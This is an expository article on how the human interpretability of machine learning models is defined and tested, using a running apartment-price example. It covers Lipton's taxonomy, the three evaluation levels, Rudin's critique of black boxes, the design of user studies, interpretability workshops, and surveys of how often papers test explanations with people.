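# Human interpretability of machine learning outputs and how it has been tested

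## What counts as an interpretable explanation

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a computer model arrives at its outputs. Machine learning is the practice of fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and these programs now help people set bail, grant credit, read medical scans and sort scientific images. Many of them involve too many arithmetic steps for anyone to follow. Researchers therefore either build models simple enough to follow or develop methods that produce explanations for more complex ones. They commonly call both the simple models and the explanations interpretable. Because this is a claim about people, researchers can test it on people, but they disagree about what the word requires and therefore about what a test should measure.

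### One price, explained twice

A model takes an input that describes a case by its features, the measured properties the model uses, and returns an output. Training sets the model's internal numbers so that its outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built a small model for experiments in which people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The model predicted the selling price from two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. It was linear, so it multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. The weight for bathrooms was $350,000. If, for illustration, the model also added $1,000 for each square foot and subtracted a constant $250,000, it would price an apartment with two bathrooms and 700 square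 feet at $1,150,000. Anyone who had the rule could check the calculation.

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of a list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to them (such as setting negative values to zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. If the input is an image, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel. The list at a later layer is called a feature vector, and it represents the image at that layer. Nobody has named these numbers. A network with millions of weights might price the same apartment at the same $1,150,000, but a printout of the weights would be useless to a buyer.

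The linear rule is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow how it works. For the network, a buyer would need a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterward. A common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For example, the rule prices a reference apartment with one bathroom and 800 square feet at $900,000. Relative to that apartment, the second bathroom scores +$350,000 and the smaller floor area scores −$100,000, which together account for the $250,000 difference in price. For an image, the method scores pixels or regions, and the scores usually appear as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map.

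The scores give less information than the rule. A buyer who has the linear model's rule can work out the scores for any apartment. For the network, a method has to estimate the scores, often by changing the input slightly and recording how the output changes, and the estimate for one apartment may not show what a third bathroom would add. The scores also depend on which apartment is used as the reference. Compared with a 400-square-foot studio with one bathroom, the same apartment's floor area scores +$300,000 instead of −$100,000. Both sets of scores are faithful, meaning they accurately describe what the linear model computed, but a person may still not understand a faithful explanation or be able to use it.

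### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Whether the price rule counts as interpretable depends first on what somebody wants from it. Lipton's workshop paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) surveyed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models and found that they differed. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model, and some wanted clues to causes in the world. Others wanted to know whether the model would hold up in new conditions, to give a decision-maker more information, or to check a decision for fairness. Lipton reads all of these as responses to a gap between the score that training optimises and what matters in use. His example is a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat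 first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

The apartment rule serves some of these purposes but not others. It shows a buyer exactly how the model reached $1,150,000. But an owner deciding whether to install a second bathroom has a causal question, and can't answer it from the weight of $350,000, even with the whole rule visible, because apartments with more bathrooms may also be in better buildings.

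Lipton used "transparency" to mean understanding how the model itself works, and he divided it into three kinds according to what the person understands. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The two-feature rule is easy to work through this way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also built an eight-feature version, which takes patience. With several hundred features, the model would still be linear but no longer simulatable. Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A price per bathroom seems to qualify, but Lipton cautioned that such weights are fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The apartment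 models illustrate this indirectly, because the experimenters held the two original weights fixed when they added six features so that the versions would match, whereas an ordinary refit would generally have changed those weights. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear regression provably reaches a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

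Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, went further and recommended that researchers treat simple and complex models alike when explaining them. That seems too strong for a model with two features, but the argument is more convincing for models with many overlapping features.

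Lipton's categories are still in use, but their meanings have changed, so readers have to check which property a writer has in mind. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the categories as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person could compute a neural network with four weights by hand even though its training would carry no guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three labels to compare models, but it applies "algorithmic transparency" to the openness of the path from input to output, whereas Lipton applied it to training. The paper still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

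Lipton's other category is post-hoc explanation, which covers text generated by a second model, pictures of what a network has learned, local accounts such as saliency maps, and explanation by example. For the apartment, an explanation by example would list the past sales whose feature vectors are closest to its own. Lipton saw value in these methods. People explain their own decisions after the fact, without access to the workings of their brains, and listeners still find the explanations informative. Post-hoc methods also let an organisation keep its most accurate model. But he worried that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce explanations that are plausible but wrong, and he compared it with admissions officers who cite "leadership" to cover discrimination.

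### Three levels of evaluation

The taxonomy sorts models and methods by their properties, and a researcher can apply most of it without involving users. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) includes the user in its definition of interpretability, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, and proposed to rely on experiments instead.

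"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that people need explanations when their statement of a problem is incomplete, which it distinguishes from uncertainty. Software that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because the problem is well studied and errors do little harm. If a lender's model of apartment prices is usually off by a known margin, the lender can account for that uncertainty in its calculations. But if the lender also wants to treat applicants fairly and cannot write down everything fairness requires, the problem statement is incomplete. No calculation inside the model will expose the omission, but an explanation gives a person the chance to notice it.

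Their lasting contribution is a scheme of evaluation with three levels, which differ in who takes part and in what the result can support.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. For the price model, mortgage officers would value actual apartments, some with the explanation and some without, and researchers would measure their errors against later sale prices. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommended a comparison with explanations from human colleagues. A good result is direct evidence that the explanation helps people do the task, but it is specific to that task and those users. This is also the most expensive kind of evidence to obtain, because a careful experiment takes a lot of experts' scarce time.

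Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, often with lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. The experimenter may show two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, the participant receives an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant says what would have to change for the model to return a different output, for example that the apartment would need 150 fewer square feet for the rule to price it at $1 million. These tasks test the explanation without the complications of a real job, but how much the results show about that job depends on how much of it the simplified task keeps.

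Functionally grounded evaluation scores a method on a computable proxy for interpretability, such as the number of features or the depth of a decision tree, without testing people. It costs almost nothing and needs no ethics approval. If the proxy is the number of features, the two-feature apartment model scores better than the eight-feature one by definition. That score is evidence of interpretability only if earlier experiments have shown that fewer features help people, which is one of the things Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues set out to measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore reserved this kind of evaluation for model classes already validated in human tests, methods too immature to test on people, and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

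"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims to help doctors should test its method with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task, while a paper that claims to produce a sparser rule list can just count the rules. To connect these levels of evaluation, the paper imagines a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to learn what makes tasks alike, such as how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and whether the question concerns one case or the model in general. The paper acknowledges that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell would require an experiment in a real application.

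### Interpretable to whom, and by how much

The phrase "a human" does not specify which person. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) separated the explanation, the information a system provides, from the interpretation, the understanding a person gains from it. On this account, interpretability varies with the person, and they proposed describing people by role. Their scenarios include a loan application, which the apartment model fits if a lender uses the predicted price to decide how much to lend a buyer.

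| Role | In the loan example | What the person wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The engineers who fitted the price model, and the firm that owns it | Where the model errs and how to improve it |
| Operator | The branch employee who enters the apartment's details | Whether the inputs are the right ones, and what to pass on |
| Executor | The senior employee who sets the terms of the loan | Whether this price is a sound basis for a decision |
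| Decision-subject | The buyer | Why the offer is low, and how to challenge or change it |
| Data-subject | Earlier owners whose sales served as training examples | What the model does with their data |
| Examiner | The regulator or ombudsman | Whether the lender complied with the rules |

The price rule with its weights suits the creator and the examiner. The branch employee may need only the attribution scores, +$350,000 and −$100,000. Earlier owners never see an output, so only openness about the system and its data can help them. If they ask for their data to be deleted, the effect depends on the model. Some methods use the stored examples directly and change at once, while a neural network stays the same until somebody retrains it. Interests also conflict, since a lender may fear that applicants who know the rule will game it. Lipton had already noted that people can raise their credit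 scores without becoming more likely to repay.

The roles can be hard to assign in practice. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor of a treatment decision. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied industry practitioners and arrived at a different set of roles: builders, breakers and consumers of models. They described interpretability as something these groups negotiate during a project. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that role-based schemes are too coarse, depict roles as fixed, and conflate what people know with what they need. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as an engineer without having the engineer's training. When researchers design an experiment, a role is at best a first description of the participants, and their knowledge and task need to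 be stated separately.

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, took relativity further and removed the human from the definition. They start from a target model, which may be a person but may equally be a simple statistical model, and ask whether some procedure can pass it information that improves its performance. Write M for the target model, I for the information, M(I) for the target model after it has received the information, and e for expected error on the cases of interest. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

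e(M(I)) ≤ δ · e(M)

and if M(I) still belongs to the same class of models as M. The second condition means that the information has to be of a kind the target can absorb: a linear model can take new weights or features, but cannot use an interaction between two features. The closer δ is to zero, the more interpretable the procedure; a value above 1 allows for information that did harm. A companion paper, *TIP* (2017), keeps the same requirement that the target's class stay fixed. An extended version of the definition adds a second number, γ, for robustness. It compares how much the target's error grows on altered or unusual cases with the information and without it.

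Suppose a buyer's price estimates are off by $200,000 on average, and by $150,000 once the buyer has seen the model's weights. Then δ is 150,000/200,000, or 0.75. Dhurandhar and colleagues' own example with a person comes from semiconductor manufacturing. They fitted a list of at most four rules to data on 8,926 wafers and showed it to an engineer, who traced a fault to certain gas flows and fixed it. The share of good wafers rose from 80% to 81%, so the share of bad ones fell from 20% to 19%, and δ is 19/20, or 0.95.

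The formula is useful because it compares performance on a stated task with and without the information, but it does not distinguish between kinds of information. A buyer who learns the true prices reaches a δ of zero without understanding anything. Likewise, the $50,000 improvement in the apartment example may come entirely from the model's predictions and not from its weights. The wafer case involves one engineer and no comparison with what he would have found unaided. Later researchers have taken a related approach, using decision theory to ask how much an explanation could improve a decision at best.

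### The case against explaining black boxes

None of these accounts rules out post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, ruled it out where a wrong decision can ruin a life. She defined a black box as a function too complicated for people to understand or kept secret by its owner, and argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead.

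Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even when an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, it may use different features. If maintenance fees rise with floor area, an explanation based on fees could reproduce the prices predicted by a network that never used fees. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can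 imitate one that does not. Rudin proposed calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations".

Many people accept black boxes because they assume that simpler models predict worse, which Rudin called a myth for structured data with meaningful features. Her group's CORELS algorithm searches for the rule list that minimises the share of errors plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently,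 about 73% of forms with 130 inputs contain at least one error.

She also offered a reason to expect such results elsewhere. Many different models can usually fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and she called these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The organisers of a 2018 competition on credit data asked for black boxes with explanations. Her group entered an interpretable additive model instead and won a recognition prize. She reported no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box approaches.

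Rudin's evidence is narrower than her conclusion. She says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy in that case and has little bearing on large networks. For images, she pointed to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, and described them as about as accurate as the networks they derive from. She granted that interpretable models require more computation and expertise, but considers this worthwhile when the stakes are high. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper, also notes that an interpretable model needs considerable subject knowledge built in to match a black box.

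Whether interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes remains an open question. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) develops the Rashomon argument and adds that researchers can now compute the Rashomon set for some model classes. It recommends interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions, especially where outcomes are noisy and similar problems have already yielded good simple models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), however, reports that an additive interpretable model was less accurate than a black box, with an AUC of 0.900 compared with 0.917. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A predictor reconstructed from the black box's explanations came close to the black box itself, so someone relying on the explanations would lose little accuracy. The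 paper presents this as leaning against Rudin's position without settling the question. That seems right, because a gap of 0.017 may or may not matter to a lender, and the test measures how much information the explanations contain, not whether people can understand it.

Other replies accept that post-hoc explanations are imperfect but dispute the conclusions critics draw from this. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that some systems are already in place or closed to inspection, so only post-hoc methods can be used on them. It also cites preliminary user studies in which people regarded a neural network with attribution scores as explainable, though this does not show that they understood it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares the methods with human experts, who also give partial accounts and suffer from confirmation bias. Science manages experts'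 bias without dismissing the experts, and the paper argues for treating post-hoc methods the same way, with stated limits and empirical validation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) records critics' further objections that such explanations are rationalisations that pacify doctors and that they can carry biases of their own.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) distinguishes between parties with shared interests and parties with opposed ones, which may be more useful than a verdict for or against post-hoc explanations. These explanations are ambiguous even for simple data, and no further analysis removes the ambiguity. In the apartment example, a lender who wants to justify a low offer can choose the 800-square-foot reference, which makes the floor area count against the apartment, while the buyer can choose the studio,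 which makes it count in the apartment's favor. Both explanations are correct, and the buyer has no way to contest the lender's choice. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model have no motive to pick the flattering reference, so the scores can help them.

### What a testable claim states

Much of the debate over black-box models does not involve users. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) saw this as part of a wider weakness in the field, where researchers relied on intuition and seldom stated a hypothesis that a result could refute. Among other things, they blamed the appeal of pictures, which can make people feel strongly that they understand a model whether or not the pictures depict it correctly. For example, they cited experiments in which several saliency methods drew nearly the same map after experimenters had replaced the network's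 trained weights with random ones, so a convincing map could owe little to what the network had learned. They also observed that many papers present explanations as being for humans but include no controlled experiment with them.

Researchers can make a vague hypothesis testable by strengthening it in stages. For example, the claim that neurons responsive to one feature are "the foundation" of a network's function is compatible with any finding. The prediction that such neurons exist can be proved wrong, but confirming it shows little. A stronger hypothesis predicts that accuracy will drop when the experimenter disables those neurons. The strongest predicts that, for images containing the feature, accuracy will drop in proportion to how selective the disabled neuron is, and tests this against a rival hypothesis that predicts a different result.

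Claims about the apartment model can be made testable in the same way. One such claim could be that adults without experience in property who see the model's weights will guess its output for new apartments with a smaller average error than similar adults who see only its predictions. This specifies the people, the task and the comparison, and it is false if the errors turn out equal. By contrast, "The two-feature model is interpretable" rules out nothing, and "People can understand the two-feature model" rules out very little, since some people surely can. Lipton had asked for something similar, writing that any assertion of interpretability should fix a specific definition, and that papers on post-hoc methods should fix an objective and show evidence of meeting it.

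Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treated interpretability as a property that nobody can observe directly. They instead studied how factors an experimenter can vary, such as the number of features, affect outcomes that can be measured. Before collecting data, they registered their hypotheses, including that people would most easily simulate a visible model with few features. For unusual apartments, on which the model errs, they chose not to predict a direction. Intuition could not have settled the question, since someone who understands the model might spot its mistake, or might follow it more readily because its reasoning looks sound.

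### The parts of a user study

A user study compares groups of people, or the same people under different conditions, and its value depends on what stays constant between them. In the first apartment experiment, 1,250 participants recruited online all judged the same apartments and saw all eight features. Those helped by a model also saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment, where the two-feature and eight-feature versions disagreed. The experimenters varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether its weights were visible or hidden.

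A control condition provides a baseline for comparison. The apartment experiment had two kinds. One group of 252 people estimated prices without a model, and comparison with them shows whether the model helps. Other groups used the model with its weights hidden, and comparison with them shows whether seeing the weights helps. A study whose only control group is unaided people cannot separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction, which is also the problem with δ described above.

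Random assignment means that chance decides which condition a participant enters. If participants chose for themselves, people who are good with numbers might pick the version with visible weights, and their smaller errors would then reflect their skill. Random assignment evens out such differences across large groups. The group size needed depends on the effect the study has to detect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their sample sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people's predictions departed from the model's.

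In a between-subjects design, each participant works under one condition and the experimenter compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant works under several conditions and the experimenter compares each person's results across them. Within-subjects designs need fewer participants, because a person who always guesses high does so under every condition, and the tendency cancels out in the comparison. But they are prone to carry-over, since someone who has seen the weight for bathrooms cannot forget it when the next condition hides it. Shuffling the order of conditions spreads this problem across them without removing it. Many studies combine the two designs. In the third apartment experiment, each participant saw one version of the model, but priced every apartment before learning of the model and again after seeing its prediction. The experimenters could then calculate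 how far each person had moved towards the model's figure. They could not have done this from a final estimate alone, because a participant who ends close to the model may have followed it or may have agreed with it from the start.

The last choice is what to record. Objective measures come from what participants do. The apartment experiments measured forward simulation by the gap between a participant's guess of the model's output and the actual output. They measured how closely people follow the model by the gap between the participant's own price and the model's, and how well people do the task by the gap between the participant's price and the true one. Subjective measures come from what participants report, such as confidence, trust or satisfaction, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. These are easy to collect, and they matter because people may refuse a tool they dislike, but they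 are poor substitutes for measures of behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the predictions of the visible two-feature model than in those of the hidden eight-feature one, but their own prices were equally close to both models' predictions. When the experimenters repeated the study with prices scaled to the US median, the difference in confidence was no longer statistically significant.

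## What the workshops asked for, and how often papers test with people

Whether researchers have to test a claim of interpretability on people depends largely on the organisers and reviewers who select papers. The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI), which first met in 2016, shows what one group of organisers asked for while the field was young. It was part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest annual meetings on machine learning. Lipton, Dhurandhar and colleagues, and Tomsett and colleagues all presented their papers at WHI. Such workshops fill a day with short talks and posters. Their proceedings usually do not count as formal publication, so authors can submit the same work elsewhere.

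### The WHI workshops

In their announcement of the 2017 meeting, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, the organisers wrote that doctors, judges and business executives were using predictive models for more of their decisions, and that the most accurate models were often black boxes that offered "little comfort to decision makers". They argued that researchers had to develop models that were interpretable as well as accurate if people were to adopt the predictions, trust them and use them safely.

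Adoption, trust and safe use all concern what people do, but the organisers did not mention user studies in any of their ten topics. Most of the topics concerned how to build or analyse models, such as learning rules, fitting sparse or additive models, interpreting black boxes and finding bugs. The two topics closest to testing with people were the psychology of human concept learning and "quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability", and a researcher could study the second using only formulas.

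The ICML call for the 2018 workshop was just as open about what evidence papers should offer. The organisers invited full papers, work in progress, position papers and descriptions of open problems, and they accepted work that had recently appeared elsewhere. They expected four pages and allowed six. Four pages leave little room to report a careful experiment, so the lack of a user study in a WHI paper is weak evidence that its authors thought one unnecessary.

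The accepted papers matched the organisers' call. The proceedings of the 2016 ICML workshop in New York contain 24 papers of about five pages each. Several are about learning rules to classify, to sort cases by risk or to describe musical composition. Two deal with tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and so lose the readability of a single tree. One of the two extracts rules from an ensemble that helps to diagnose breast MRI scans. Three papers present visual tools. One analyses European Union regulations on algorithmic decisions and the "right to explanation". Another compares where people and neural networks look when they answer questions about an image, and is one of the few whose titles suggest data from people.

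ICML's 2017 proceedings, from Sydney, are much shorter, with nine papers. They include Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition of δ-interpretability, a method for consistent attribution scores for tree ensembles, a dataset of reasoning problems with explanations, and a discussion of the motives for transparency. None of the titles mentions an experiment with people.

By the Stockholm meeting a year later, post-hoc explanation took up more of the programme. The 17 papers in ICML's 2018 proceedings cover explanations that contrast one output with another, saliency maps that average over added noise, and counterfactual explanations in plain language, along with a few papers on rules and trees. Two papers are about checking explanation methods, one by testing their robustness and the other by benchmarking estimates of feature importance, and both kinds of check can be done without human participants.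 One title, on whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it, clearly indicates a user study. Another paper, on finding new things in large image collections, claims interpretability for a scientific task.

The WHI papers by Lipton, Dhurandhar and colleagues, and Tomsett and colleagues, one from each year, relied mainly on definitions, a formula and imagined scenarios. That is reasonable for papers about what interpretability means. A test is more necessary when a paper presents a new rule learner as interpretable, but titles are a poor guide to whether one was done. "Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification", from 2016, could describe a paper in which researchers count the conditions in each rule or one in which they ask people to apply the rules. The 50 titles from these three years therefore show what the papers were about, but not what share of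 them included tests with people.

In 2019 the organisers merged the fourth WHI with a workshop on interactive data analysis. The topics for the joint event, ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019), included "design, testing and assessment" of interactive systems for data analytics, but not of explanations. The programme also included a discussion of more than an hour on California's Senate Bill 10, which concerns pretrial release and detention. The fifth WHI was held under its own name in 2020. Its ICML description repeats much of the 2017 text, including the remark that this is "a very exciting time to study interpretable machine learning". It adds that interpretability connects machine learning with research on reasoning and planning, but still does not mention testing with people.

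### From understanding to action

Later workshops moved further from the person reading a rule list. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations to find out which parts do what. Researchers in this area held workshops at ICML in 2024 and at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in 2025. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the organisers announced their return to ICML and invited work on methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory. An evaluation in this field need not involve users. A researcher may disable a component of the network and check whether the output changes as predicted, in the way Leavitt and Morcos recommended.

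A second series, on actionable interpretability, started from the complaint that such findings seldom change anything. It began at ICML in 2025 and has a 2026 edition at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). In the first call (Actionable Interpretability Workshop, 2025), the organisers asked for applications to problems such as bias and false statements by language models, uses in fields such as healthcare and finance, and measurements of real-world impact. They also asked for comparisons with techniques that don't require insight into a model, including prompting (rewording the instructions a model receives) and fine-tuning (training it further on selected examples). WHI's topic lists had not included such comparisons. The organisers also invited papers arguing that actionability is the wrong goal.

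The ICML programme for that day lists nearly 90 posters. Most of the titles describe something a developer could do to a model, and more than a dozen mention steering, which means altering a model's internal activity to change its outputs. A handful concern human judgement, such as one that reconsiders using crowd workers to evaluate explanations of individual neurons.

Several people involved in the workshop drew on its discussions in a position paper. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has enough methods but lacks a standard for judging them. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights inform actions towards some goal outside interpretability, and they define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

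They grade actionability on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation, which is how much evidence they have that the action helps. Suppose engineers study a neural network that prices apartments. If they write only that their findings "could support fairer valuations", both grades are low. If they identify 200 past sales that distort prices in one district and propose removing them from the training data, concreteness is high but validation is still low. If they then retrain the network and show that its errors fall in that district and do not rise elsewhere, both are high.

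Orgad and colleagues place published work on the same scale. One early study found that certain layers of a language model behave like a memory that stores values under keys. It recommended no particular action, but it pointed later researchers towards methods for editing single facts in a model, which score high on both concreteness and validation. Some proposals for checking scientific models, meant to justify trust in their predictions, are concrete but lack validation. The paper gives no example of work that is vague but well validated, presumably because researchers can't test an action until someone specifies it.

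As evidence that many researchers fall short, Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to the 2025 workshop were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Because one objection was enough, the figure doesn't show the reviewers' collective verdict. Nor is it a rate for the whole field, since the authors had chosen to submit to a workshop on this subject. Orgad and colleagues also cite a citation analysis, which found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas and seldom credit the papers with changing how they train, design or evaluate models.

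The definition of an action includes something like a control condition, because it depends on what people would have done otherwise. Orgad and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with other interpretability methods. A technique can outperform every other interpretability method and still be worse than a better-worded instruction. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

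Research can pass this test without anyone outside the laboratory understanding the model. If engineers make a language model invent fewer facts by suppressing one internal signal, the result is actionable even if no user learns why. Conversely, a person may predict every output of the two-feature apartment model and still make the same offer as before. The two standards overlap when the action is itself a human decision. One of the paper's highly rated examples is a study that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to strong players, which could work only if the players understood them.

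For decisions by a model's users, Orgad and colleagues list three criteria: whether explanations improve performance on the task, whether people can understand them, and whether they stay stable when the case changes slightly. They write that testing the first typically requires experiments with people, which matter because earlier studies suggest explanations do not reliably help. They are less demanding about the second. They cite one approach that checks whether an explanation corresponds to concepts experts already use, such as the clinical scores by which doctors grade organ failure, and another that checks whether it looks reasonable by common sense. An explanation in familiar terms has a better chance of being useful to a doctor, but passing such a check does not show that any doctor has understood it. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, this kind of check counts as functionally grounded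 evaluation.

Some researchers object to the whole standard. David Bau, for example, has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet tell which findings will become useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and say they want the field to track actionability without requiring it of every paper. The early work on memory in language models supports both sides, because it led to no actions at first but to several later.

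### Counting the studies

Workshop calls show what organisers wanted, but not how often researchers test their claims on people. At least four groups have gone through papers to find out.

The earliest and smallest count comes from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*. They suspected that researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for users, as programmers had once designed software for other programmers. They scanned the 23 articles on a reading list for a workshop on explainable AI, held at a general AI conference in 2017. The organisers had compiled the list from the research community's suggestions, so it reflects what people in the field considered relevant, not what the workshop accepted. They set aside one survey from cognitive science and five articles they judged off topic. Of the remaining 17, three were reviews or position papers with nothing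 to evaluate. Four of the other 14 (29%) evaluated their explanations with data from human behaviour. Miller and colleagues called the scan illustrative and far from comprehensive.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) later published a much larger review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and anything off topic left 361, of which 312 introduced a new method. They then read the main text of each.

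Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the 312 papers relied on anecdotal evidence alone, usually a few examples that look convincing. Authors can cherry-pick these examples, and even honestly chosen ones are hard to interpret. A saliency map that highlights a bird's beak looks right, but the network may have used the background, and if the map highlights the background, readers can't tell from the picture whether the method failed or the network really did use it. Another 58% of the papers contained some quantitative evaluation. User studies appeared in 22%, and 23% of these studies involved experts in the relevant field, which is about 16 papers, or 5% of the total. They classed only these as application-grounded.

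From 2016 to 2020 the share of papers with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, but the share with a user study stayed near 20%, so the improvement came mainly from computed measures. Some authors skipped evaluation because they considered their model interpretable by design. Nauta and colleagues reply with Lipton's point that even a transparent model can grow too large for a person to follow.

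*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.7% of explainable AI papers tested their methods on people. The team worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research literature that also covers preprints. They found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. A second search kept the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of these and found that 128 had tested the method on people, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic. The 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254.

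Suh and colleagues cite the two earlier counts as support but misdescribe the first. They say the 23 articles were published at the workshop and that none included empirical testing, whereas Miller and colleagues found four on-topic articles that did.

### Why one count gives 22% and another 0.7%

Most of the gap comes from how the reviewers searched. Nauta and colleagues read all 312 papers, so they could find a user study described anywhere in the text. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that their second search returned, and counted the other 18,001 as having no human test. Abstracts are short, and authors presenting a new algorithm may not mention their user study there.

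The wording of the search makes this worse. To qualify, a title or abstract needed a word such as "human" or "user" next to, or nearly next to, "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback", "interview" or one of some variants. The search did not include "study", although "user study" is the usual name for this kind of experiment. It would have missed an abstract that reported "a user study with 60 nurses" unless the abstract also contained one of the qualifying phrases.

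The two reviews also covered different papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers from selective conferences that introduced a method. The larger set of 18,254 papers spans many fields and includes any paper that mentions explainable AI in its abstract, even if the researchers only applied an existing method to their own data. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some of this work, such as using explanations to make scientific discoveries, may not need a broad test of interpretability. Including such papers lowers the percentage without showing that researchers skipped a test they should have run.

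The 0.7% is therefore a lower bound on the share of the papers that tested with people. The paper's title presents 1% as an upper limit, but the method cannot establish an upper limit.

Suh and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They reply that even if their search criteria were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of the papers would have a human evaluation. This shows that their conclusion does not depend on a few missed papers. But they did not measure how many they missed, and the error could be larger than a factor of ten. If 11% of the unread papers contained a user study, the search would have missed about 2,000 such papers. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of the 18,001 unread papers would give a usable estimate of how many were missed.

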